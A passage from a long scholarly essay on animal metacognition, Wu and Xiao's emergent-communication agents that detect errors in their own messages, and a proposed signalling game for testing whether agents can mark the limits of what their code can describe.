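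An animal might also decline because no answer attracts it strongly enough. In this experiment the monkeys had to accept the test before they could touch either image, so answering did not compete directly with declining. Other researchers have the animal bet on its answer after giving it. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes a study by Kornell, Son and Terrace in which monkeys picked a remembered picture out of nine and then chose between a risky icon and a safe one. The risky icon gave a large reward for a correct answer and nothing for an error, while the safe one always gave a small reward. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after correct answers than after errors.

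The most direct way to answer the objection that animals are responding to learned cues is to change the task. An animal that has learned to press the third button at medium density has no reason to press it appropriately in a memory test. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, Templer and Hampton (2011) gave six monkeys a series of tests to see whether their use of the decline response generalised. Other researchers withheld feedback until the end of a block of trials, which makes it hard for an animal to connect a time-out with a particular stimulus.

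Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report a consensus that simple associative learning cannot fully explain the behaviour of nonhuman primates, and that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own cognitive processes. The evidence for capuchin monkeys remains unclear. Subias and colleagues add that people may also rely on external cues when they judge their own memory, so using a cue does not automatically rule out metacognition (the monitoring and control of one's own thinking). Hampton (2019) takes a similarly moderate position, that some of this behaviour in animals appears to rest on introspection.

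The dispute is now about what the monitoring amounts to. According to Peter Carruthers and his co-authors, an animal may respond to a sense of risk or to anxiety without being aware that it is uncertain. Josef Perner similarly distinguishes being in a state from knowing that one is in it. Subias and colleagues respond with studies in which memory and the judgement about it did not match. Some monkeys with impaired prefrontal function retained information but behaved as if they lacked it. Others misjudged how well they would do because of irrelevant features, such as how similar the images were.

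If anxiety rose whenever an animal's memory was poor and led it to decline, declining would still be a limit signal, because it would track the animal's own state. The learned-cue explanation is a much more serious objection, because if it is right, the response tracks the stimulus instead.

Even successful monitoring of this kind falls short of judging that something is ineffable. The monkeys decline because they don't know the answer, which is a case of perceptual uncertainty. These experiments never put them in a position where they knew an answer but had no way to give it. Their declining also isn't a message to anyone. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, point out that animals which opt out of hard tests do not then invent symbols for their inner states. In their view, people talk about qualia because they have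 a strong drive to be understood, and experience is far too rich for words to satisfy that drive. Artificial agents have no such drive unless the game's reward gives them one.

### Forced trials and new cases for artificial agents

Some controls from the animal studies would be easy to use with networks. An experimenter could block the decline symbol on a third of trials, so that the sender has to describe the target, and compare the receiver's success on those trials with its success on the rest. Withholding feedback is even easier, since the experimenter can stop all learning before the test.

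It is harder to rule out that the sender declines because of how the stimulus looks. In a network without random elements, the input determines the internal state, so any signal that tracks the state can also be predicted from the input. The experimenter could add a little noise inside the sender and show it the same colour many times, so that its internal state varied while the colour stayed the same. If the sender declined mainly when its state had lost the information about the colour, a learned response to that colour could not explain it. This is equivalent to comparing chosen and forced tests after the same delay.

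Generalisation matters at least as much for networks as for monkeys, because training rewards any cue that works. Suppose a sender learns to decline for colours between green and blue, the only ones its code describes badly. The experimenter could then stop training and remove the word for red. If the sender's signal depends on what its words can convey, it should start declining for reds too, whereas a sender that had merely learned a response to blue-greens would still decline only for those. A sender using a more general cue, such as how unusual an input is, could still pass some of these tests, so the new cases should include common inputs as well as rare ones. Declining correctly in those cases would be much better evidence than declining correctly only where training had already penalised mistakes.

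## A 2026 experiment on agents that signal their own states

The monkeys' choices depended on their own memories, but they were not communicating with anyone when they declined a test. Wu and Xiao trained artificial agents that send messages about themselves and react when one of their messages goes wrong. Their experiment comes closer to a limit signal than any described so far, although the agents detect a different kind of failure.

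### Neither a checklist nor a built-in module

Researchers who ask whether an AI system could be conscious often check an existing system against a list of indicators drawn from theories of consciousness. Others build a new system with a component that some theory calls for, such as a model of the system's own attention. Wu and Xiao object that a checklist can only test for what is already on it. A built-in module makes the argument circular, because any interesting behaviour may just reflect what the designer assumed, as it did in Shlegeris's program.

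They propose a "generative" method instead. The experimenter gives agents a task, but no language, no component that represents the agent itself and no word for "I", and then looks at what forms in training. They contrast this with a thought experiment that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, attributed to the researcher Ilya Sutskever. In it, developers remove every mention of consciousness from a model's training data, then describe experience to the model to see if it recognises the idea at once. Their own method starts with almost no human ideas and adds tasks, rather than removing ideas from a system full of them. It is slow, and each pair of agents needed about seven hours on a data-centre chip to learn to tell each other which of three states they were in.

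Wu and Xiao start from the philosopher Todd Moody's argument that zombies would never have come up with the concept of consciousness, but they suspend judgement on whether their agents experience anything. They call this "epoché", a term from phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear to us. They ask only whether the agents develop structures that resemble what theories of consciousness presuppose.

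This allows an experiment to answer the question. The paper suggests it also guarantees that whatever emerges is free of the experimenters' ideas about consciousness, but it does not. The decision to give the agents feedback on their own messages, for example, reflects an interest in self-monitoring. The paper concedes a similar point when it calls the influence of human language minimal rather than absent, since people designed the environment, the networks and the reward.

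### Three states, seven symbols and an echo

At the start of each game, two agents each receive a private state, which is 0, 1 or 2, and a context, which is a number from 0 to 5. The game has ten steps. The agents receive their own state only at the first one, so they have to remember it. At every step each agent sends one symbol and chooses two actions, one that depends on its own state and one that depends on its partner's. The correct action for a state s is

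(s + c + t) mod 3,

where c is the acting agent's context, t is the step, counted from 0 to 9, and "mod 3" means the remainder after dividing by 3. Suppose an agent in state 1 has context 4, its partner is in state 2, and the step is 3. The correct action for its own state is 8 mod 3 = 2, and the correct action for its partner's is 9 mod 3 = 0. It can work out the first alone, but it needs a message from its partner for the second.

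The agents are recurrent networks with separate weights. Each carries some of its activity, here 128 numbers, from one step to the next. A message is one of six content tokens or a seventh symbol that stands for silence. The agents share the reward for correct actions, but each loses reward for every content token it sends. This penalty rises to 0.025 per token by the end of training. An agent that stays silent for a whole game loses 0.05, which discourages the pair from abandoning communication.

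In the last phase of training, once the agents can play, the researchers replace a quarter of the messages with a random symbol on the way to the partner. At the next step the sender receives an echo, which is a copy of the symbol that actually went out. An agent could detect an error by comparing the echo with the symbol it chose, but no part of the network does this when training starts, and no separate reward encourages it.

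### What the agents learned

Wu and Xiao trained ten pairs of agents from different random starts. Without messages, agents chose the right action for their partner's state with chance accuracy (0.333). With messages, their accuracy rose to 0.911, close to the highest expected average of 0.933. No message arrives before the first of the ten actions, so agents have to guess that one even if they get the other nine right.

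No two pairs developed the same code. Networks gained only about 0.04 in reward from each other's messages if they had not trained together, compared with 0.29 if they had. The messages depended on the sender's own state and hardly at all on its context or its partner's state. One would expect this, since an agent's own state is the only information it has that its partner needs.

The paper uses "self-referential" only in this sense. The code has no symbol for "I". The channel already identifies the sender, so a token can simply stand for "state 2". Wu and Xiao suggest that a separate word for the speaker might emerge if several agents shared an unlabelled channel, but they have not tested this.

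Probes recovered an agent's own state from its activity with perfect accuracy at all ten steps. Their accuracy on the partner's state was at chance at the first step but reached 0.999 by the third. The more important probes, applied after the echo had arrived, tested for the agent's previous message. They recovered the token the agent had chosen, which the paper calls the intended token, with an accuracy of 1.000, and the token actually transmitted with an accuracy of 0.747.

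Wu and Xiao take this gap as evidence that the agent compares the echo with what it "meant" to send, but the gap alone does not establish this. Noise affects only a quarter of messages, so a probe that always output the intended token would identify the transmitted one at least 75 per cent of the time. The two figures show that the network keeps a record of its choice, but a network that did not use the echo could also produce them.

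A probe that predicted whether noise had affected the previous message provides better evidence. It was right 93.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for always answering "no". It also worked on most kinds of noise the agents had never encountered. In the most important of these tests, the replacement symbol was drawn from the agent's own usual choices, so it did not look odd in itself, and the probe still scored 0.87. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers described this information as partly separate from the network's record of the token. They withdrew that claim in the current version because they could not remove the token information cleanly enough to test it.

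### What each control rules out

Wu and Xiao also tested what the agents did when the echo was wrong. They ran each game twice with the same random numbers. In one run, the echo at a chosen step matched the symbol the agent had sent. In the other, they replaced it with a different symbol, while the partner still received the correct one. They compared how likely the agent was to speak at the next step in the two runs.

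A mismatched echo raised the probability of speaking by 0.231 on average. The researchers repeated the test on agents trained with other kinds of feedback.

| Feedback during training | Pairs | Rise in speaking after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Echo of the agent's own message | 10 | +0.231 |
| The agent's message from another game (yoked) | 10 | about 0 |
| Both agents' messages, in random order and unlabelled | 5 | +0.235 |

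Each yoked agent received as feedback a message it had sent at the same step of a different game. This feedback had the same mix of symbols as a real echo but no connection with what the agent had just sent. The yoked agents learned the task about as well as the others but did not react to mismatches at all, so an extra stream of familiar symbols is not enough to produce the response. The result is less surprising than the size of the difference suggests, because training does not push a network to use an input that predicts nothing. Changing the yoked symbol barely changed the network's internal activity.

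Another concern is that giving the echo its own slot in effect told the agent which input was about itself. The unlabelled condition therefore shuffled the slots. Agents still reacted to a change in their own message, and much less to a change in their partner's (+0.070), so they must have learned some way to tell the two apart. Wu and Xiao acknowledge that an agent need not remember what it sent to do this. Each network has its own dialect, so an agent might recognise its own symbols by their usual frequencies.

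Another ten pairs trained without the echo. They communicated almost as well, with a gain from messages of 0.283 instead of 0.288, but did not speak more after an error. Learning to communicate is therefore not enough to make a recurrent network respond to errors in this way. Probes could still detect errors in these agents, though only towards the end of a game rather than immediately as with the echo, probably because the agents had picked up indirect clues by then.

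The paper's argument that agents compare the echo with their intention, and not with what was really transmitted, is weaker than it appears. It rests on tests in which the researchers either altered the symbol that went out or let the right symbol go out and altered only the echo. Speaking rose by 0.141 in both cases, on a slightly different measure from the one in the table. But the echo is the agent's only source of information about what was transmitted, and the partner chose its latest message before it received the altered symbol. The agent therefore had the same inputs in both tests when it decided whether to speak, so the results could hardly have differed.

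In a more informative variant, the sender's state sometimes changes in the middle of a game. After a change, agents were more likely to speak even if the echo matched (+0.523). When a state change and a mismatch coincided, the agent sent the token for its new state more than 99.9 per cent of the time. It almost never repeated its old message or copied the echo, so the response is not a fixed reflex to do either. This analysis covers only four pairs, and only the roughly one-fifth of cases in which the three possible replies were different symbols.

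These results fit a fairly simple rule that an agent speaks when the last symbol its partner received does not suit the agent's current state. A mismatch and a change of state both create that situation. The rule would also explain why a mismatch added almost nothing to speaking after the state had changed, although some agents were already speaking nearly every time and had little room to increase.

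### How much the pairs differed

All ten pairs that trained with an echo showed the response, but its size ranged from 0.118 to 0.370. In a separate analysis, Wu and Xiao sorted the pairs by how often they spoke after an error. Three did so more than 20 per cent of the time, five between 9 and 10 per cent, and two less than 2 per cent.

The messages agents sent after an error helped their partners somewhat. The researchers replaced each such message with one from another game, compared the partner's accuracy in the two cases, and subtracted the value that a message at that step would have had anyway. For errors at step 2, the original message raised the partner's accuracy by 0.079 on average, with gains below 0.01 in three pairs and 0.189 in the best. The average gain was 0.250 for errors at step 1 and indistinguishable from zero for errors at step 3. Under the noise level used in training,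 the gain was 0.111 with an echo, but yoked agents, which do not react to errors, also had a gain of 0.061. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from sending another message at all.

It is also unclear what the agents were communicating. In the original game, when an agent spoke after a forced error, it sent the token it had first intended in only 5 per cent of cases, which is less than chance, and the wrong token that the echo had just returned in 39 per cent. With six tokens for three states, a pair could use one token to announce a state and another to correct an error. That would explain why agents rarely repeated their intended token, but not why they copied the wrong one. "Repair" may therefore overstate what most pairs do, even though the extra message helps on average.

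### Whether this is more than a thermostat

Wu and Xiao argue that their agents differ from a thermometer because they detect errors and act on them, whereas a thermometer cannot correct a bad reading. But a thermostat also detects errors and acts on them. It compares the temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off, yet people don't generally think that it monitors itself.

They answer that the agent's target has a different source from a thermostat's. A person sets the thermostat's target, and an engineer decides how the device uses it. The agent's target is the message it has just chosen, in a code that the pair worked out during training. Training rewarded only correct actions, and every pair developed a different code, so the designers cannot have supplied the code.

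This is a good answer to the objection that the researchers built the result in, but a poor one to the objection that the mechanism is just a feedback loop. If an engineer copied a trained agent's weights by hand into a new network, the copy would behave identically, but its target would come from a designer. If only the original monitors itself, that difference is due entirely to the networks' histories.

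A thermostat's loop concerns the temperature of a room, while the agent's loop concerns its own output. Ordinary machines have loops like that too. In early Ethernet networks, computers shared one cable, and each listened while sending. If another signal garbled its message, it stopped and tried again later. Engineers designed that behaviour, whereas the agents learned something similar, so the experiment is interesting as a study of how such behaviour originates. But most people would not call an Ethernet card self-aware, and the agents' loop does not obviously do anything more sophisticated.

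The agents could succeed without the echo, as the paper emphasises, but the reward gives them a good reason to learn to use it. If an agent's partner has the wrong idea of its state, the partner's action fails and the shared reward for that step drops by 0.5. Sending a correction lowers the reward by at most 0.025, so corrections are worthwhile even if only one in 20 prevents such a failure. The echo probably adds little to overall success because agents already send a content token about every two steps, which corrects many errors without anyone noticing them.

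The experiment shows that agents can learn to signal something about their own communication without any human text, if the environment gives them the relevant information and a reason to use it. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to see a limit signal emerge, but it is weaker evidence about whether one would emerge in an environment that was not arranged to favour it.

### The agents never run out of words

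These agents cannot reach an expressive limit, because a single token can convey the sender's whole state. Identifying one of three equally likely states takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and a token chosen from the six content tokens can carry up to log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. The agents need only half of that vocabulary to give each state its own token.

Wu and Xiao call the channel narrow because its seven symbols cannot cover the nine possible combinations of both agents' states. But no agent needs to send a combination, because each already has its own state and needs only the other's.

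The messages do omit the sender's context. The network's activity probably contains it, since the agent needs it for its own actions, so it is unsaid detail by the definition used here. But the partner has no use for it. With six contexts and six content tokens, a pair with a reason to exchange contexts could easily do so. The omission comes from the task, not the vocabulary, as in the games that Kharitonov and colleagues designed.

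The agents detect that a message went wrong, whereas a limit signal would have to indicate that a correct message conveys too little. In a hypothetical game with twelve states, six tokens and a single message, if each token covered two states, every message would leave out one bit. On a clear channel, the echo would always match the sender's choice, so an agent that compared the two would find nothing wrong, however much the message left out.

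Checking the echo against its present state, as the simpler rule suggests, would not help the agent detect the omission either. The token would fit that state because it would be the best one available. To detect the omission, the agent would need to register how many other states the token would also fit. This is close to the quantity that Ji and colleagues think a brain might estimate, and nothing in Wu and Xiao's experiment gives an agent a reason to calculate it.

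The paper draws a related contrast with attention schema theory, the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's proposal that people believe they have subjective experience because the brain's model of its own attention is simplified and inaccurate. The agents' monitoring is about as accurate as the channel allows, and it covers only what they sent, not the process that selected it.

Silence does not signal a limit here either. An agent may be silent because its partner already has the right state or because another token would not help enough to be worth sending, and it always has a suitable token if it needs one. Silence is common enough to make errors harder to detect. When noise replaced a message with silence, the probe for errors scored 0.773, barely better than always answering "no". If agents in another game did run out of words, they would have to use silence to signal that too, or find another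 symbol for it.

### Looking for a self, or for the structure of experience

Other researchers have looked for structures related to consciousness in trained agents that had no one to communicate with. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) describes an experiment by Mathis Immertreu and colleagues, based on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's theory that consciousness builds on the brain's models of the body and the world. They trained agents in MiniHack, a set of simple game worlds, and used probes to recover the agents' positions from their internal activity. The probes worked best for agents that had recurrent memory and could see only part of their surroundings.

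Wu and Xiao describe the result as a rudimentary self-model. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* treats it more cautiously, as a possible precursor that falls short of a full self-model. The caution seems right, since an agent that navigates has to track its own position, and even a simple machine like a robot vacuum cleaner does that. The experiment also involved no messages, so it cannot show whether an agent would communicate its internal state, let alone the parts it could not describe.

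Taniguchi, Oizumi and colleagues (2024), in *Constructive Approach to Bidirectional Influence between Qualia Structure and Language Emergence*, address what experience is like, not who has it. Qualia structure is their term for the relations among experiences, such as red being closer to pink than to blue. They propose that developing a shared language aligns agents' internal representations as well as letting them exchange information. To study this, they would build systems in which language emerges and compare the relations among the systems' internal states with the similarities that people report. They accept models trained on human data. This makes sense for their purpose, but it would rule out any conclusion about whether an idea can arise without human text. They also say that a match in structure would not be enough to show consciousness.

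If they are right that language changes the agents' internal representations, a limit signal faces another obstacle. As the code settles, two shades that share a word might become more alike inside the sender, until it could no longer tell them apart. Its messages would leave out less and less of what it represented, but only because it was losing the detail.

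## A game in which signalling the limits of description would pay

No published experiment appears to have tested for a limit signal. Wu and Xiao's agents come closest, but they always have a token that conveys their whole state. In *Visual Theory of Mind Enables the Invention of Writing Systems*, Spiegel, Gelfond and Konidaris (2025) trained agents that cannot express everything. A speaker had to draw with a few simple curves, and a listener interpreted the drawing with the same network it used for ordinary pictures. Some things were too complex to draw convincingly. To bridge this "signification gap", the researchers built in a calculation that made agents more sensitive to things that are hard to draw. The agents therefore have a quantity that tracks the limits of their medium, but they use it to communicate better and are not rewarded for indicating that a drawing falls short.

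A test for a limit signal needs a game that rewards one. Nobody has run the game proposed here, and its figures are calculations.

### Why ordinary games do not reward the signal

In the earlier example with 1,024 colours and 64 messages, each message covers 16 colours. A receiver that has learned the code can already identify those 16. The remark "this is incomplete" adds no information, because it is true of every message.

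The same holds for uneven codes. If one message covers 512 colours and the others about eight each, the first is much vaguer, but the receiver knows that too. In general, let R be the remark. If R depends only on the message M, then

I(X;R|M) ≤ H(R|M) = 0,

so the remark reveals nothing further about the colour X. A remark that varied among the 16 colours would reveal something. If the sender added it for four of them, the receiver could narrow the 16 down to four or twelve. But the remark would then work as an extra colour word, and it would be a better one if it split the group into eight and eight.

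The remark also takes up room. Suppose the receiver has to choose between the target and one other colour drawn at random. With 64 messages, by the earlier calculation, its success rate is 1 − 15/(2 × 1,023), or 99.27 per cent. If the sender reserves one of its six bits for the remark, it has only 32 descriptions left, each covering 32 colours. Now 31 other colours share the target's message instead of 15, and the success rate falls to

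1 − 31/(2 × 1,023) = 98.48 per cent.

The remark roughly doubles the error rate without helping the receiver, so training would push the sender to use the sixth bit for colour. A newcomer who did not know the code might benefit from a warning that its words are vague, but would first have to learn what the warning means.

The signal is useful only if the receiver can respond to a poor description in some way other than guessing, and if the rest of the message does not reveal when to do so.

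### Paying to look

Suppose the sender sees a coloured tile, which has a scribble on it in 10 per cent of trials. The sender describes the tile with two symbols, as before, then adds a third symbol with two possible values and no fixed meaning. The receiver then decides whether to accept a penalty of 0.2 to inspect the tile. The candidates appear only after this decision.

On ordinary trials, the candidates are two plain tiles of different colours. On scribbled trials, there are four candidates, one for each combination of two colours and two scribbles. The inspection shows the receiver the scribble in grey, so it still needs the message to identify the colour. If the inspection also showed the colour, the agents could drop the description and use one message that meant "look".

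The experimenter also has to make sure that the agents' messages cannot distinguish the target scribble from the one it is paired with. Otherwise the agents could use one message for round scribbles and another for angular ones, for example, which would separate about half of all random pairs. A program therefore runs the sender on other scribbles and chooses one that produces exactly the same message as the target, so the messages cannot separate the two however the agents divide up the scribbles. If there are thousands of scribbles, nearly every one will have a match.

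The candidates must appear only after the receiver has decided whether to inspect. Otherwise the receiver would notice that two of them fitted the message and could inspect without any signal. The sender must not see the other candidates, or the agents could use a code that compares them, as in the game with two photographs.

The agents share a reward of 1 for a correct choice and a penalty for inspecting. The table does not account for the small rate of colour errors calculated above.

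| Receiver's policy | Plain tiles (90% of trials) | Scribbled tiles (10%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never inspect | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Always inspect | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Inspect on a signal | 1 | 0.8 | 0.98 |

The agents could instead use the third symbol for finer colour names, but that would add less than 0.004 to the average reward, whereas the signal adds 0.03.

If inspections reduced only the receiver's reward, the sender would gain nothing by withholding the signal on plain tiles. It might always send the signal, and the receiver would learn to ignore it.

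The game also has to make the scribble impossible to describe, rather than just penalise describing it. *Context-dependent communication under environmental constraints* (2023) reports earlier game-theoretic work in which partly ambiguous language was the most likely result of evolution when signalling reduced the sender's payoff by at least about as much as disambiguation reduced the receiver's. If a full description of a scribble reduced the payoff by 0.3 and inspection reduced it by only 0.2, agents in this game would do better to leave out the description and inspect. The omission would not show an expressive limit, because the agents would have the words for a full description.

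### Why agents might not find the signal

Nothing guarantees that training would discover the signal, because an inaccurate one makes things worse. Suppose the sender gives it on a fraction d of scribbled tiles and, by mistake, on a fraction f of plain ones. If the receiver inspects whenever it gets the signal, the average reward is

0.95 + 0.03d − 0.18f.

This is higher than 0.95 only if d is more than six times f, so a sender that signals on 90 per cent of scribbled tiles must signal on fewer than 15 per cent of plain ones. Inspecting is worthwhile for the receiver only if the signal raises the probability of a scribble from 10 per cent to more than 40. Early in training the sender uses the third symbol almost at random, so the receiver will learn to ignore it, and the sender will then gain nothing by using it more accurately.

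Making scribbles more common at the start would help. If 40 per cent of tiles had one, never inspecting and always inspecting would both earn 0.80, and inspecting on the signal would earn

0.80 + 0.12(d − f).

Now any tendency to signal more often on scribbled tiles raises the reward, and a perfect signal earns 0.92. The experimenter could start there and lower the share to 10 per cent once the agents had developed the signal. If they failed to develop it even at the higher starting share, that would be stronger evidence than a failure when starting at 10 per cent.

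### Is it only a word for scribbles?

If the agents succeed, a sceptic can say that the third symbol means "scribbled" and that the receiver has learned to inspect scribbled tiles. On this reading, the agents have acquired one more word for a class of stimuli, and the word has nothing to do with the limits of their language.

The sceptic would be right that this result could not rule out the signal meaning only "scribbled". In training, every scribbled tile has more detail than the code can describe and no plain tile does, so the sender's behaviour fits "scribbled", "my words leave something out" and the command "inspect" equally well. *On Assertoric and Directive Signals and the Evolution of Dynamic Meaning* notes that the meanings that evolve in Lewis's signalling games often seem to be hybrids of assertions and instructions.

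Theories of content do not settle the matter either. Nicholas Shea and colleagues distinguish the information a signal carries from a kind of content that depends on the consequences that keep the signal in use. The third symbol carries as much information about scribbles as about the code's shortcomings. It stays in use because inspecting works, and inspecting works because the message left out something decisive. This slightly favours reading the symbol as signalling a limit of description, but reading it as "scribbled" explains the success just as well.

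The receiver's behaviour cannot show which reading is correct. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) measures how similarly two agents interpret signals when they coordinate from separate environments and share little except a signal and a reward. In the inspection game, the receiver could treat the symbol as a bare instruction whatever made the sender choose it, so the important tests are those of the sender.

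The symbol can mark a class of tiles and still signal a limit of description, because calling something indescribable also puts it in a class. It matters whether a tile belongs to that class because it is scribbled or because the code cannot describe it. Only the second reason depends on the code as well as the tile, so an experimenter can separate the two by changing the code and leaving the tile alone, as in the earlier idea of removing the word for red.

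### Messages that are out of order

One way is to disable some of the 64 messages in each game and tell the sender which ones work. When the message for a tile's colour is disabled, the sender cannot describe the tile, and the receiver has to inspect it, which in this version shows the colour. In another game that message may work and the sender can describe the same tile as usual, so no class of tiles predicts when the signal is useful.

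The list is essential because without it the sender could not detect that the experimenter had blocked a message, and even a sender that tracked its limits would fail the test.

A sender could still pass by learning 64 separate rules, such as "signal if the tile is dark green and message 17 is out of order". To rule this out, the experimenter should leave some combinations out of training and test them later. Each input in those combinations should still be active at some point in training. In Wu and Xiao's experiment, the agents chose actions at close to chance in new contexts, because each one used an input that had never been active in training, so they could not have learned what it did. Message 17 should therefore often be out of order in training, but never when the target is one of its colours. If the sender then signals correctly the first time the two occur together, it has learned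 something more general than a list of rules.

### Further tests on the sender

The experiment should use a probe to check that the sender still retains the details of the scribble when it produces its symbols. If the network has erased them by then, the third symbol can only mean that there was a scribble, not that the sender retains which one it was. The sender may need a second task, such as redrawing the tile from memory, to keep the network from erasing these details.

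However, a network can hold a state and act on it without reporting it, even when a probe can read that state. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inject a "pain state" into a language model. The state changes the model's behaviour, and a probe can read it at the point where the answer forms. Yet the model's reports hardly differ from those in matched control conditions, with a single excess of 2.2 percentage points.

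The signal should also distinguish a tile the agent cannot describe from one it cannot see clearly. The basic game gives the agent no reason to make this distinction, because inspecting the tile helps in both cases. The opt-out experiments with monkeys had a similar limitation, since declining a test was useful whatever kept the monkey from answering.

To give the agents a reason to distinguish a lack of words from a blurred view, the experimenter can offer the receiver two remedies and let it choose at most one. Either remedy reduces the reward by 0.2. The receiver can get a copy of the sender's view, which helps if that view is sharp but the sender lacks words for it. Or it can give the sender a second, sharper look and receive another message, which helps if the view was blurred but the code has a word for the detail. The third symbol now needs three values, one for each remedy and one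 for neither.

| Sender's view | The code has a word for the detail | No message covers the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Describe the tile | Signal a limit, and the receiver buys a copy of the view |
| Blurred | Signal uncertainty, and the receiver buys a second look | Neither purchase helps |

Suppose 10 per cent of trials involve a sharp view but no word, 10 per cent involve a blurred view but a word, and the rest involve no problem. With a separate signal for each problem, the agents earn an average of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. With one signal for both, the receiver buys the right remedy only half the time and earns 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55 on problem trials. The average is then 0.91, hardly better than the 0.90 for guessing. Distinguishing the two problems is therefore worth 0.05 per trial, more than the signal was worth in the basic game.

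The experimenter can save for testing the last combination, a blurred view of a tile the sender has no word for. A copy of the sender's view would not help, because the view is too blurred to identify the tile. A sender that signals an expressive limit in the strict sense should therefore not send its signal, while one whose symbol means "scribble" would probably use it whenever it could still make out a scribble.

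After training the sender on scribbles, the experimenter might show it tiles with a new kind of detail that it also has no words for, such as an irregular notch in one edge. The part of the network that processes images should already have learned to redraw notches, without any messages, so that a failure could not simply mean that it had never learned to perceive them. If the sender immediately used the same symbol for notched tiles as for scribbled ones, "scribbled" would be a poor translation of that symbol.

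The signal could still mean "unusual". As a control, the experimenter should include plain tiles in very rare colours that an existing message describes well. If the signal marks the limits of description, it should not appear with these tiles.

The signal should also stop when the agents acquire a word for the detail. But ordinary training would make it stop whatever it means, because once the agents have the word, inspecting lowers the reward by 0.2 without helping. To avoid this, the experimenter can disable both inspection and the third symbol while the pair learns words for a few particular notches. The test is the first set of trials after the options return, before further training can change the agents' behaviour. The symbol should disappear for the notches that now have words and remain for scribbles. Other pairs should learn new words for something unrelated, to check that the extra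 training does not just disrupt the third symbol.

Whether a network could pass this test depends on how it produces the signal. Before choosing its words, the sender scores every available word for how well it fits the tile. If the third symbol depends on the best score, a new word will automatically raise that score and switch the signal off, but if the symbol depends directly on the image, a new word will make no difference. Many networks pass only the chosen word to the next step, so the designer may have to pass on its score as well.

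Finally, changing the sender's internal state should change the signal. The experimenter can show the sender the same tile twice, once when the message for it works and once when it does not, and calculate the difference in the network's activity. Adding this difference while the sender looks at another tile that it can describe should produce the third symbol, and subtracting it while the sender looks at a tile that it cannot describe should remove the symbol. The two descriptive symbols should stay much the same, since otherwise the change may only have disrupted the network. The experimenter should calculate the difference from one set of tiles and test it on another, or they may only be copying a reaction to a particular colour.

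With this many tests, researchers could easily find a favourable pattern after seeing the results. Wu and Xiao fixed the rule for judging their yoked control before they had its results, and the same precaution would be sensible here. They also treated each trained pair as one observation, however many games it played, because thousands of games by one pair are little evidence of what other pairs would learn.

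### Four claims of increasing strength

A positive result could support any of four claims, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The message loses information that the sender retains | A measured loss and a successful probe | A narrow channel |
| A symbol marks a class of stimuli | Consistent use, and an effect on the receiver | The class, and a reward for marking it |
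| A symbol marks a gap between the sender's state and its message | Use that follows the code as well as the image, extends to new cases and changes with the internal state | A reward, and information about which messages work |
| The agent signals that no message could close the gap | A distinction between a poor choice of message and a lack of any adequate message, extended to new messages and details | Depends on the game, but probably a great deal |

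Information can be lost without any signal, and without an internal estimate of the kind that Ji and colleagues propose. The basic inspection game could support the claim that a symbol marks a class, which is probably the most likely kind of success. This would be a modest result, because the designer has chosen the class and made it affect the agents' reward.

The claim most worth testing is that a symbol marks a gap between what the sender's state contains and what the message can convey. Such a symbol would have to depend on both, whereas a class word depends only on the image, and an error signal like the one in Wu and Xiao's experiment depends on whether the right symbol arrived. The tests with messages out of order, new details and new words all check whether the signal follows the relation between state and message.

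The strongest claim says more than that the present message falls short. Write "m conveys x" if message m conveys detail x. A sender that marks a gap indicates, of the message m it is sending, that m does not convey x. A sender that signals that no message could close the gap indicates that

for every message m, m does not convey x.

The sender therefore needs something like generality, to cover messages it is not sending. It also needs something like negation, because the lack of a suitable message is not a feature of the tile or of any single message.

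In a game with only one message, behaviour cannot separate the two claims, because if the sender always chooses its best message and that message is inadequate, all the others are too. The game would have to include cases in which the first message is poor but another would help. The receiver could pay 0.05 for another message or 0.2 to inspect, and could again buy only one. If each remedy is the right one in 10 per cent of trials, the agents earn 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.975 with separate signals for the two. With a single signal they earn at most 0.96, by having the receiver inspect whenever it is sent. The incentive to use separate signals is only 0.015, and a sceptic could still say that the agents have learned two class words, so all the earlier tests would apply to this distinction too.

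A network might manage a limited form of generality and negation without symbols for "all" or "not". It could score how well each of its 64 messages fits the tile, and signal if the highest score is below some threshold. If even the highest score is too low, none of the messages fits. But this would be established only for the sender's current messages, not for longer ones or for words the pair has yet to invent. People who call an experience ineffable usually mean more than that they happen to lack a word for it, and it is hard to see what behaviour in a game like this would show that an agent meant more.

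Experiments on negation suggest how much help agents need even with a simpler version. *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents* (Todd, Steinert-Threlkeld and Potts, 2020) uses a game in which every state has an opposite, as danger is the opposite of safety. With eight states, the agents had only five symbols, so they could describe every state only by using four symbols to name states and the fifth to mean "the opposite of". Without it, they could succeed at most half the time.

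The agents had a built-in operation that turned each state into its opposite, and had to learn which symbol should trigger it. In groups of two neural agents, average peak success was 85 per cent with eight states and 76 per cent with 16. In a harder version, the agents also had to choose whether the special symbol would negate, act as an ordinary word or do nothing, and success fell to 81 and 67 per cent respectively. With five agents and 16 states, it was 57 per cent, not clearly above the 50 per cent possible without negation, although the best run reached 84 per cent.

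Even when researchers supplied the negation operation, larger groups had difficulty learning to use it. It was also the wrong kind of negation for signalling the limits of description, because the opposite of a state is another state, which a message can name. "No message conveys this" is not the opposite of any state in the game, and expressing it requires an operation on the code itself.

It is hard to get agents to develop general terms for a related reason. *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (2021) argues that simple reference games are unlikely to produce words for abstract ideas, because agents can succeed by referring to particular objects. It proposes games about sets instead. In one, the sender and receiver see different examples of the same concept, such as red triangles, so describing a single picture helps little.

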